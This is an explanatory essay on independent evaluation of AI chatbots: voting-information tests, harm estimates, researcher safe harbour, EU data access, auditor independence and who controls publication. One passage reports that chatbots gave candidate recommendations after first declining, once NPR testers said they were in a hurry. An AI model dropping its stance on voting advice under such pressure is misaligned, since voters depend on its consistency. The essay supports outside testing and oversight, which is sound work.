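A large test before the November 2026 US midterm elections shows how much outsiders can do without special access, and what developers can then object to. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a US nonprofit, commissioned the test from Dewey Digital, part of the consultancy Dewey Square Group. It covered seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google Search, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Gardner (2026) reported for IFPG, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, that the team had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close House, Senate and governor's races by late October.

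The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions. The questions were about who was likely to win, what the candidates stood for and how to vote. This is a good way to keep testers from inventing odd questions, although people may write longer messages to a chatbot than they type into a search box.

In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The most serious errors, found in 5.9% of answers, could have led a voter to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step. Error rates depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If each of the seven products contributed the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%.

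The team asked four of its questions in Spanish for races in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, and 32% of the Spanish voting answers were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Such responses give no false information, so counting only wrong answers would have missed them, but they leave Spanish speakers with less help.

The researchers based some test questions on opponents' attacks, but used only attacks on Democratic candidates. This partisan tilt limits what the study can show about political balance, though it has little bearing on whether a stated registration deadline was correct.

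McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported the findings for NPR, the US public radio network, on 2 November. NPR also ran its own small test, which Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises along with the companies' replies. NPR's reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative voter. OpenAI objected that the experiment set out to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. The objection is fair about how often such exchanges happen, but it is not unusual for a voter to be in a hurry.

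### Testing the product people use

Anthropic's spokesperson, Michael Aciman, objected to the IFPG study, pointing out that IFPG had done part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them comparable. Microsoft said it had "made improvements" to Copilot's answers about elections. That statement doesn't dispute the figure of one in four, and readers can't tell from it what the figure is now.

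Anthropic's point is sound in principle. A consumer app can give the model extra instructions, search the web by default or put a link to an official election site beside the answer, and a model queried through the API may have none of these. Anthropic had also recently changed the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve replies to people asking for voting advice, which a tester using only the API would not have noticed.

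IFPG's reply is reassuring only if its comparison was large enough. At the usual 80% power, detecting a fall from one wrong answer in three to one in four takes about 460 questions on each interface. A check with 50 questions on each could easily miss a safeguard that prevented half of the errors. IFPG described the comparison as internal, and publishing the paired answers would let others judge it. Anthropic could also have run the same questions on Claude.ai and published the result, since it had more access to its own product than anyone else.

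Testers use APIs because typing 150,000 questions by hand is impractical. An API also lets them fix the settings, which makes a test easier to repeat. A practical compromise is to run most of the test through the API and put a random subset of the questions to the consumer product on the same day. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes a voting test run on consumer products from the start. The testers used a free ChatGPT account, and tried Google's AI both in a private browser window and through an account with a browsing history, because an answer may depend on what the company already knows about the user.

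Testing a developer's own app can also be a mistake, because many businesses build services on the developer's API, and their customers get whatever safeguards those businesses add. To evaluate a hospital's chatbot built on Claude, an outsider would need to test that chatbot rather than Claude.ai.

### From a failure rate to a number of people

A failure rate, even on the right product, is not a rate of harm. The number of people who get a bad reply in a week is

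users × share who raise the subject × share of those who get a bad reply

and only some of them will act on the reply or suffer from it. A test supplies an estimate of the last factor in the formula. Developers hold the records for the other two.

OpenAI's October 2025 report on sensitive conversations is a rare case of a developer publishing the middle factor, which for explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent was 0.15% of weekly users. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, so the number of people was at least

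800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 a week.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap and many of the same people return each week, so adding the two figures or multiplying a weekly figure by 52 would count some people more than once.

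Outsiders cannot work out from OpenAI's published figures how many people receive a non-compliant reply about self-harm or suicide. Multiplying 1.2 million by the 9% of replies that failed OpenAI's test on these topics gives 108,000 people, but the test conversations were deliberately hard, so replies in ordinary ones should fail less often. For real traffic, OpenAI reported only that non-compliant replies had fallen by an estimated 65%. If the rate fell from 10% to 3.5%, about 42,000 people a week would still get such a reply, assuming one relevant exchange each. If it fell from 1% to 0.35%, the number would be 4,200. Both are consistent with everything OpenAI published.

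Outsiders cannot check the 0.15% either. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, because these conversations are so rare that small detection errors matter. It estimated that 0.05% of messages, or one in 2,000, contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. If a detector caught every such message but also wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the others, about half of the messages it flagged would be false alarms.

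Anthropic released similar figures about elections a year later in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). An analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week found that 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, and that about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. Aciman cited the 0.01% in response to NPR's test. Even if all 250,000 conversations had been American, 0.01% would be only about 25, so the estimate is rough. It also has no bearing on IFPG's main finding, which was about wrong facts rather than endorsements.

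The sample's timing also matters, because it came from late September. Anthropic reports in *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) that on Election Day more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. It also found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding on obscure contests, such as judicial races or ballot measures. Selective publication can therefore distort usage figures as well as test results. To estimate how many voters Claude misled, an outsider would still need the total number of conversations and the share about voting logistics.

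IFPG's 13.9% is an average over a sample of answers, but a typical voter's experience also depends on which chatbot they use. If most people who ask a chatbot about voting ask ChatGPT, the rate they encounter will be closer to one in ten.

### What outsiders can measure for themselves

Surveys can supply some of the information that developers withhold. UK AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that around one in eight UK voters turned to chatbots for answers at the time of the general election. The institute also tested how using a chatbot affected people's knowledge of political issues and found little evidence that it left them less informed. This result is compatible with the American test, because a chatbot can explain party policies well on the whole and still get a registration deadline wrong, which can keep someone from voting.

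Survey figures need as much care as test scores. The States United Democracy Center cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of US adults used chatbots and about four in ten adults used them to search for information. McQue cites a Pew survey from the same year, probably the same one, but reports that 42% of chatbot users searched for information this way, which would be only about a fifth of adults. An estimate of how many voters are exposed to errors could therefore be off by a factor of two, depending on which account is right. Surveys are also poor at finding people in crisis, who may not want to tell an interviewer what they told a chatbot.

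Researchers can ask users to donate their chats. The Allen Institute for AI gathered about a million conversations for its WildChat dataset by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share their chats. Donated chats contain real wording and real replies, so they are valuable for writing test cases, but they are less useful for estimating how common a rare harm is. If 10,000 typical ChatGPT users donated a week of conversations, OpenAI's estimate implies that about 15 of them would show signs of suicidal planning. The actual number would probably be lower, because people tend to hold back their most painful conversations and those who died cannot consent.

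Incident reports fill some of that gap, because families, doctors and journalists can describe cases that no donor would share. They show that a kind of harm occurs, sometimes in enough detail to identify the AI reply that preceded it. But without usage figures they cannot show how often it occurs, and one widely publicised lawsuit can prompt many people to report older cases.

Together, these sources can give a rough range. Suppose a survey found that 250,000 people in one state had asked a chatbot how to vote, and a test of the products they used found that 5.9% of answers were seriously misleading. If each person asked one question, about 14,750 people would have received a seriously misleading answer. A follow-up survey could then estimate how many had checked the answer elsewhere. The range would be wide, but a developer that thought it too high could publish its own figures.

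### Account bans, lawsuits and safe harbour

Uninvited testers take a legal risk that invited ones do not. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid users from bypassing safeguards or automatically collecting answers from the consumer website. A study of self-harm or fraud also requires sending messages that look like misuse. If the developer closes the account halfway through, the researchers may lose the study. That risk may deter small organisations from starting one.

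In 2024 Shayne Longpre and a large group of researchers proposed a safe harbour from lawsuits and account bans for good-faith safety researchers who followed rules on disclosure. They suggested that developers could let universities or other trusted bodies decide who qualified, since a developer that picks its own critics can leave out the harshest. Developers could still act against anyone who harmed real users or published stolen data.

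Protections for outside researchers have improved only partly since then. Several developers already protected people who reported security holes, but a false polling date or a biased reply is not usually considered a security hole. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes, published a standard safe-harbour promise for AI research, but it binds only companies that adopt it.

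American law gives outside evaluators little protection. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt research on bias and other harmful AI output from the ban on breaking digital locks, reasoning that researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their platforms rather than from the ban. Kalkar and colleagues list eight enacted or proposed US measures and mention immunity from lawsuits for evaluators in only one, a federal discussion draft of June 2026. The draft would protect licensed organisations that assess frontier models for catastrophic risks, but not a charity that tests voting advice without an invitation. Connecticut's pilot scheme, by contrast, gives companies that pass verification some help with evidence in civil cases.

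Developers could easily grant a safe harbour, and it would remove a real deterrent, but it would not have given IFPG any usage figures.

### Data access under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further and requires some companies to give researchers internal data. This obligation applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request the data to study systemic risks in the EU. These risks include effects on elections, minors and mental well-being, so many social harms would qualify. The article also gives researchers access to data that is already public on the platform, but this is of little use for studying private conversations with a chatbot.

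Vetted researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. They must also show that their request is "necessary for, and proportionate to" the purpose of the research. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would endanger its security or trade secrets, but it must propose another way to meet the researchers' need.

Article 40 is most likely to cover chatbot features that are part of a designated platform or search engine. In March 2024 the Commission used the Act to question Google Search, Bing and several social networks about the risks of generative AI. Researchers studying how AI Overviews answered questions about a European election would therefore have a reasonable basis for requesting data. They could not use the article to study answers about the American midterms, because the risk has to arise in the EU.

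A standalone chatbot fits the Act less neatly, since it is neither a place where users publish to one another nor simply a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold of 45 million. But the duty to open records begins only after the Commission designates a service. If a designation covered only the search feature, a conversation about suicide in which ChatGPT ran no search might fall outside it. That could exclude most of the relevant evidence about people in crisis. A chatbot below the threshold would not be subject to Article 40, however harmful its behaviour.

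### Secrets and refused requests

Developers have good reasons not to give outside evaluators everything. Conversations in which people disclose suicidal plans are among the most sensitive records a company can hold, and a leak would be a serious social harm. A detailed description of a safety filter helps people who want to get past it. Evaluators may also work for competing developers and carry what they learn from one to the next.

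Most of these concerns are reasons to control access rather than refuse it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that an evaluator write a plan before testing that states the question, the system version, the people affected and the evidence needed. An oversight body would check that the request was proportionate and that the evaluator's staff and computers were secure. The evaluator would then sign an enforceable confidentiality agreement and work in a controlled environment, or "data vault", that restricts copying. Anyone who mishandled the data would risk losing their licence. Evaluators placed inside a company can get similar access by contract, though the company helps to set the terms.

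Testers also need to keep their held-out test sets secret. Ben Bucknall and colleagues argued in 2025 that outside evaluation therefore needs "mutual privacy", in which the developer does not see the test and the evaluator does not see the model's inner workings. One method is to run the model and the test inside a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip that releases only the agreed result. Cryptographic methods can offer similar protection without special hardware, but they are generally still far too slow for large models. With an enclave, someone still has to confirm that the model inside it is the one the public uses.

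Finding out how common a behaviour is often requires less data than a company might fear. To estimate how often a chatbot fails people in crisis, an evaluator could supply a rubric and an automated grader, and the developer could apply them to a random sample of conversations. The developer would release how many conversations it examined, how many were about suicide and in how many the chatbot failed. After software had removed names and other identifying details, a few vetted clinicians could check some of the verdicts in a secure room, so no transcript would have to leave the building.

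An evaluator will still not get everything it requests. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an arbitration authority make the final decision when the evaluator and the company cannot agree, and that the report separate what passed, what failed and what the evaluator could not assess. They want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a company gains nothing by withholding records. The rule must also guard against an evaluator that demands far more than it needs and then blames the company for the gap. Recording the evaluation plan in advance makes this easier to spot.

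Applying the rule to the voting test would separate two claims that were conflated in the public argument. IFPG's evidence that one in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong would still hold for the interface on which IFPG collected it. If IFPG's comparison with the web version proved too small, the finding for Claude.ai would be "insufficient evidence" until somebody ran the questions there and published the answers.

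## Who pays and chooses the evaluator

An outside evaluator with good tests and full access can still write a misleading report if its next contract depends on pleasing the developer. Nobody has run an experiment on this in AI. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how pollution auditors got their work and measured the effect on the audit reports (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

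### An experiment with pollution auditors

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor. The plant picks and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and files the results. The safeguards were sensible on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports.

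The safeguards failed. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost an estimated 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. They reported that particulates from boiler chimneys were within the legal limit at 93% of plants, and only just within it at 73%. When technical staff from engineering colleges measured the same pollutant at the same plants, 59% of the readings were over the limit.

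Duflo and colleagues ran their trial with the regulator, on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck 20% of the auditors' readings.
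- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the ordinary system, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant to be within a limit. The changes cut these false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

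About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also enlarged the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

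The trial cannot show which of the four changes caused the results, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues also expected the changes to depend on one another. A central pool alone would not stop a plant from choosing a lenient auditor, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the measurements. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, although something else may have changed at those plants at the same time. A government that copied only the central pool could not assume it would get the same results. The trial also doesn't show whether companies would accept a levy, since the researchers raised the money themselves.

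Rechecks would be cheap for a chatbot evaluation. Suppose an evaluator reports that a chatbot fails in 3% of conversations about suicide when the true figure is 10%. A second team runs 100 conversations from the same suite and challenges the report if it finds eight or more failures. If the conversations are independent, the team would challenge an accurate report of 3% about 1% of the time and the false one about 79% of the time. Having three experts read the 100 transcripts would cost $7,500 at the rates in the illustrative budget for a suite.

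But a recheck needs an agreed standard. Gujarat law limited particulates to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so an auditor who wanted to please a plant had to falsify a number. An AI evaluator who wants to please a developer can instead write a lenient rubric, and a recheck under the same rubric would confirm the result.

### The credit rating agencies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess the securities they were selling. Kalkar and colleagues point out that a bank could go to another agency if the first did not give its securities a top rating. Many securities built on risky mortgages ended up with the top rating.

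Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that help explain what went wrong. One compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. The other study found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team with closer ties to the business side. The agency already had the expertise to do better, so hiring better analysts would not have solved the problem.

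In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to require payment upfront. That presumably made it harder for a bank to withhold the fee over a disappointing rating, but the bank could still choose a different agency next time.

### Who funds AI evaluators now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 workshop paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning, traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that did them and to those organisations' funders. Developers did 68% of the evaluations internally. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards, and some of them receive money from developers they help to evaluate. Their other funding comes largely from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

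When funding is concentrated, one donor's change of plan could weaken several evaluators at once. Agreement between two evaluators is also less informative if the same donor paid both to study the same question. Concentration does not prove bias, however, since any young field has few funders. The paper could map only disclosed funding, and system cards seldom mention tests that the developer did not invite.

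The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, stating that safety claims rest "entirely" on tests by the companies or by vendors they selected. That overlooks studies the companies didn't invite, such as Transluce's study of suicide and the test of voting answers. But it is nearly true of tests before a model's release, because outsiders need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

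### The evaluators' own rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to define independence more precisely. Its 2025 standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. Its September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, covers evaluators who work inside a company and has more than 100 signatories.

In the most detailed criticism, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have large gaps. The table lists the main rules alongside these gaps.

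| Source of pressure | Rule | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The letter bars frontier AI companies from owning or governing an embedded evaluator. AEF-1 requires disclosure of ownership by a competitor. | AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a competitor to control the evaluator |
| Other business | The letter bars other significant commercial business with the company | Someone has to decide what is "significant" |
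| Fees | The letter bars any payment or reward that depends on the findings | A flat fee still leaves the evaluator hoping for the next contract |
| Jobs | AEF-1 includes a check on employment | The check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |
| Donors | The letter requires evaluators to disclose and mitigate potential conflicts | Under AEF-1, donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies |
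| Future access | None that removes the pressure | The developer need not invite a harsh evaluator back |

Bak-Coleman shows how these gaps could combine by inventing an evaluator who gives his shares in a developer to his sister, who still works there. The evaluator also takes funding from their father's charity after the father has been asked to invest in the developer. During the evaluation, the sister offers him a job at four times his salary. The example is exaggerated, and the letter's general duty to mitigate conflicts should cover some of it. However, a general duty leaves evaluators to judge their own conflicts, and a specific rule against discussing jobs during an evaluation would be easy to write.

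An evaluator's dependence on developers for future access is harder to address. Even an evaluator that refuses all payment needs the developer's permission to see the next model, so the developer can punish it by refusing access. Kalkar and colleagues, citing AEF-1, note that developers can also make good work difficult by allowing very little time for it. Rules for evaluators cannot fix either problem unless developers give up some control over whom they invite and when.

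*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies shopping around for an easier auditor. It also proposes compulsory disclosure of financial relationships and cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction. A long cooling-off period would shrink the already small supply of qualified people, so it would make more sense to apply it to those who lead an evaluation or sign its conclusions than to every clinician who grades transcripts. Several contributors work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the demand for audits, though their proposals would also restrict them.

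### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI committed to placing independent evaluators inside their labs. The Forum's letter also links to posts by Elon Musk and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft as evidence that support for the idea had spread.

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluation arrangement on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, the AI business of the large consultancy Accenture, leads the work. Its evaluators attack the models as a malicious user would, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. They get access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch a model develop in training, follow decisions about its release and question staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

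The announcement acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture but says pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic's candour is welcome, but until such funding exists, it both chooses and pays its evaluator, as the plants did in Gujarat.

Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group built around Claude and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it, according to Anthropic (2025). If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude marked down job applicants from one ethnic group, the finding could hurt a product their colleagues sell. The Forum published its letter on the same day as the Accenture announcement, and the deal does not seem to meet the letter's condition on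 other significant business.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published four weeks later, requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could plausibly meet these criteria, because a consultancy of its size can survive the loss of one client. But the managers responsible for its Claude business may care a great deal about keeping it. In its favour, Accenture knows how businesses use AI, and clients harmed by a flaw it had concealed would have good reason to leave.

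The same update also named as evaluators METR, a nonprofit that has begun to receive employee-like access, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks. The Forum's letter asks for several evaluators, which makes it harder for a developer to rely on a single friendly one. SecureBio says it follows AEF-1 and that developers have no authority to redact unfavourable findings, though what embedded evaluators may publish is already in dispute. Neither organisation specialises in crisis advice, voting information or discrimination, so social harms could still get little attention even under a good contract.

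Evaluators face a subtler pressure when they work alongside the people they evaluate. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more hopeful, since the same audit firms reported more honestly when their incentives changed. But those auditors visited each plant for about three days a year, whereas an embedded evaluator may share an office with the developer's staff for months. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares embedded evaluators with resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In the United States, however, resident inspectors work for the nuclear regulator, and the plant does not choose them.

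### Careers, beliefs and causes

Bak-Coleman also objects to who the evaluators are. A METR board member used to advise Transluce. The head of Guidelight, another member of the Forum, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran a philanthropic organisation's AI programme. Bak-Coleman says many of the Forum's members grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it will do the most good and has given much attention to the danger of an AI catastrophe.

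People who have worked for a developer know which records to request, and excluding them all would leave few candidates. A belief that AI could be catastrophic also gives an evaluator no obvious reason to flatter the companies that build it. Transluce, for example, published unwelcome findings about eight developers' models. Bias is a stronger concern in the choice of subjects. Even if every study is honest, a donor who fears engineered pandemics may pay for ten studies of biological weapons before one of false polling dates.

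Kalkar and colleagues would address this by having lawmakers, not evaluators, decide which risks need independent evaluation. They belong to organisations that promote testing AI in everyday settings, so they too have an interest in favouring such tests. Their rule would at least make the decision public and let voters challenge it at an election.

Evaluators without a paying client depend on attention. A charity that finds a chatbot mostly safe will get less press coverage than one that calls it an unacceptable risk, and coverage helps to attract donations. Favouring alarming results can mislead in the same way as a developer's selective reporting. If five groups each test 200 prompts on a model whose true failure rate is 10%, the highest result will average about 12.5%, and that result is the most likely to be reported in the news.

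Developers have the data, money and audience to answer an exaggerated finding. People harmed by a chatbot usually lack the money and audience to challenge a lenient one, which is a reason to worry somewhat more about lenient outsiders than alarmist ones. Exaggeration is still worth preventing, and outside groups can help by registering their tests in advance and publishing all the results. Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid paying evaluators more for finding more failures.

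Campaign groups also have causes to advance. The 2026 voting test drew some of its questions from political attacks, all of them on Democrats. Because their source was public, readers could see the bias and discount the affected results. But campaigners may be the only people willing to test for a harm that no company or large donor cares about. On a contested subject, a funder could ask groups with opposing views to agree on the questions before the test is run.

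Commercial evaluators want repeat business, and a reputation for leniency was an advantage in Gujarat, where the plants chose their own evaluators. Evaluators usually argue that nobody would buy reports from a firm known for leniency, which holds when the people who rely on the reports choose the firm. Firms can also profit from stricter rules. Avani Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a loophole in the White House accord, in which companies pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators, and asks who audits the auditors. The question is a good one, but requiring accreditation would bring Schellman customers.

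### Who can punish an unwelcome result

Every source of funding makes an evaluator somewhat dependent on the funder. Funding models differ mainly in who can penalise the evaluator for an honest report.

| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can punish it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | The developer, by hiring another firm next time |
| Voluntary industry pool | The pool's managers | Large contributors, by leaving or paying less |
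| Compulsory levy | An independent administrator | Legislators, by changing the law, perhaps after lobbying |
| Government budget | A public agency | Ministers or legislators, by cutting the budget |
| Philanthropy | The donor | The donor, by not renewing the grant |
| Buyers or insurers | The buyer or insurer | The buyer, if it has already committed itself to the product |

A developer can pay for an evaluation without choosing the evaluator. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to have a review by a "skilled person". The firm always pays, but the regulator can appoint the reviewer. If a regulator appointed AI evaluators this way, developers would lose their main means of influencing them, and taxpayers would not bear the cost. An evaluator might still hope for private work from the developer later, so the arrangement would need a rule on other business between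 them.

A voluntary pool is easier to start. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into an AI Assessment Fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the founding members. No evaluator would then depend on a single developer. But if two or three companies supplied most of the money, any of them could threaten to leave after a harsh report, and the Forum, as an industry body, would have its members' interests to consider.

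A trust can protect money that a company has already handed over. Meta put an initial $130 million over six years into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta cannot dismiss board members, because their contracts are with the trust and a separate group of trustees must consent before a contract ends early. However, Kalkar and colleagues note that the board still needs Meta to add money from time to time. The protection therefore weakens as each payment is spent.

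Kalkar and colleagues prefer a compulsory levy. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American public companies and collects fees that those companies must pay by law. In their design, one body decides which evaluators are qualified, and a separately governed fund administrator collects the fees, assigns the work and pays for it. Neither developers nor evaluators help run the fund.

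For each assignment, qualified evaluators would first submit plans for the test. A committee would judge competence and security, then compare prices only among the plans that were good enough. Its members would declare conflicts of interest and step aside if they had one. If several evaluators qualified, the committee would rotate the work or hold a competition. The developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Payment would depend on milestones, such as delivering the evidence, and the administrator would not see the findings. A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, which neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto.

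This design comes closer than the other models to the Gujarat reforms, with a central fund, assigned evaluators and money for rechecks. It leaves out the bonus for accuracy, perhaps wisely, since accuracy is harder to define for a conversation than for chimney emissions. It also makes the committee powerful. If its members share one view of which methods are sound, an evaluator with an unusual approach may never get an assignment, whatever the developers think of it. The grants set aside for new entrants would help a little.

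Cost should not be an obstacle. At the illustrative cost of $174,750 each, suites for 20 social harms in English would cost about $3.5 million. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $400 million a year in embedded evaluation, so the suites would take less than 1% of one year's spending. Even if paying engineers and managers made the true cost five times as high, it would be under 5%. The difficulty is passing legislation, because companies would have to pay for tests they could neither choose nor stop.

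Government funding removes the developer's direct control over an evaluator's income, but a minister who wants AI investment may not welcome a damaging report about a large investor. A government may also lose interest in some tests, such as those for racial bias, after an election. Mixed funding reduces that risk. For example, the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and has separate committees to oversee research and review the results.

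Philanthropy already pays for much of the work that developers did not request. Tech Policy Press calls this funding unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. The online essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* offers a partial remedy. It argues that no single funder should be essential to any evaluator and that AI companies should have no seats on evaluators' boards. An evaluator with five donors who each give 20% of its funding can survive the loss of one, but it is still at risk if a single report could lead all five to withdraw.

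Buyers have the most direct interest in an accurate evaluation before they sign a contract. A school system choosing between chatbots gains nothing from a flattering test, but an official who has already bought one may prefer not to learn that it was a mistake. Individual buyers also have little reason to pay for a full evaluation that others can use for free. Insurers can spread the cost over many customers, and they lose money if they underestimate a risk, but they are only interested in harms that lead to claims. An insurer might well pay to find out how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice to suicidal teenagers, because their families could sue. It has little reason to test whether the chatbot gives voters the wrong registration deadline, because that mistake will rarely cost it anything.

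## Who controls publication and what a report must say

The contract that sets an evaluator's fee usually also determines who reads the results first, who can change them and whether they are published. Evaluators who test a model uninvited have no such contract, but they still have to decide what to show the developer before publication and how much of the test to publish.

### From the draft to the public

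A finding from an invited test may go through several steps before anyone outside the two organisations reads it.

| Step | Purpose | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Advance view | The developer can check the facts and prepare a reply | It can also patch the tested examples and leave the underlying fault |
| Corrections | The evaluator fixes mistakes | The developer will mostly point out mistakes that make its model look worse |
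| Cuts | The report leaves out personal data, trade secrets and ways round a safeguard | A cut may remove the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion |
| Embargo | The developer has time to fix a dangerous fault before others exploit it | The report may come out too late to be useful |
| Approval | The developer can enforce the agreed cuts | It can also block a conclusion it dislikes |
| Release and reply | Readers see the finding and the developer's answer together | They may see only a summary in the developer's own document |

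Delays make reports less useful because models change quickly. Kalkar and colleagues cite a tracker showing that leading labs average about two months between releases, so a report held back for 60 days may describe a model that the developer has already replaced. Elections leave even less time. NPR reported the results of the 2026 voting test the day before the election, and a two-week embargo would have delayed them until after polling day. For most social harms, ten working days should be enough time for the developer to reply, after which the evaluator would publish with or without a reply. If a chatbot is giving voters the wrong deadline, the evaluator should tell the developer at once instead of waiting for a finished draft.

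Correcting grading errors can bias a result even when every correction is right. Suppose a model fails in 100 of 1,000 conversations. The automated grader catches 70 of these failures and wrongly fails 30 acceptable conversations, so the draft reports the correct failure rate, 10%. The developer then reviews only the conversations marked as failures and shows that 30 were acceptable. The published rate drops to 7% because nobody has checked the passes for the 30 failures the grader missed. To avoid this, the evaluator should have experts recheck a random sample of the passes too, and adjust the rate for both kinds of error.

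### The terms developers set

OpenAI's process for approving what invited testers publish combines several of these steps. OpenAI also puts summaries of outside assessments in its system cards and says it supports assessors in publishing more detailed work. A summary in a system card reaches many readers, but the developer edits the card.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators working inside AI companies should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the negotiations, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. The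 measures under discussion included having lab employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

These fears are reasonable, but both measures have drawbacks. Staff may speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is listening. A ban on working at two labs would do little damage if it covered only individuals, but a ban covering whole organisations would mean that no evaluator could compare two companies with inside access to both.

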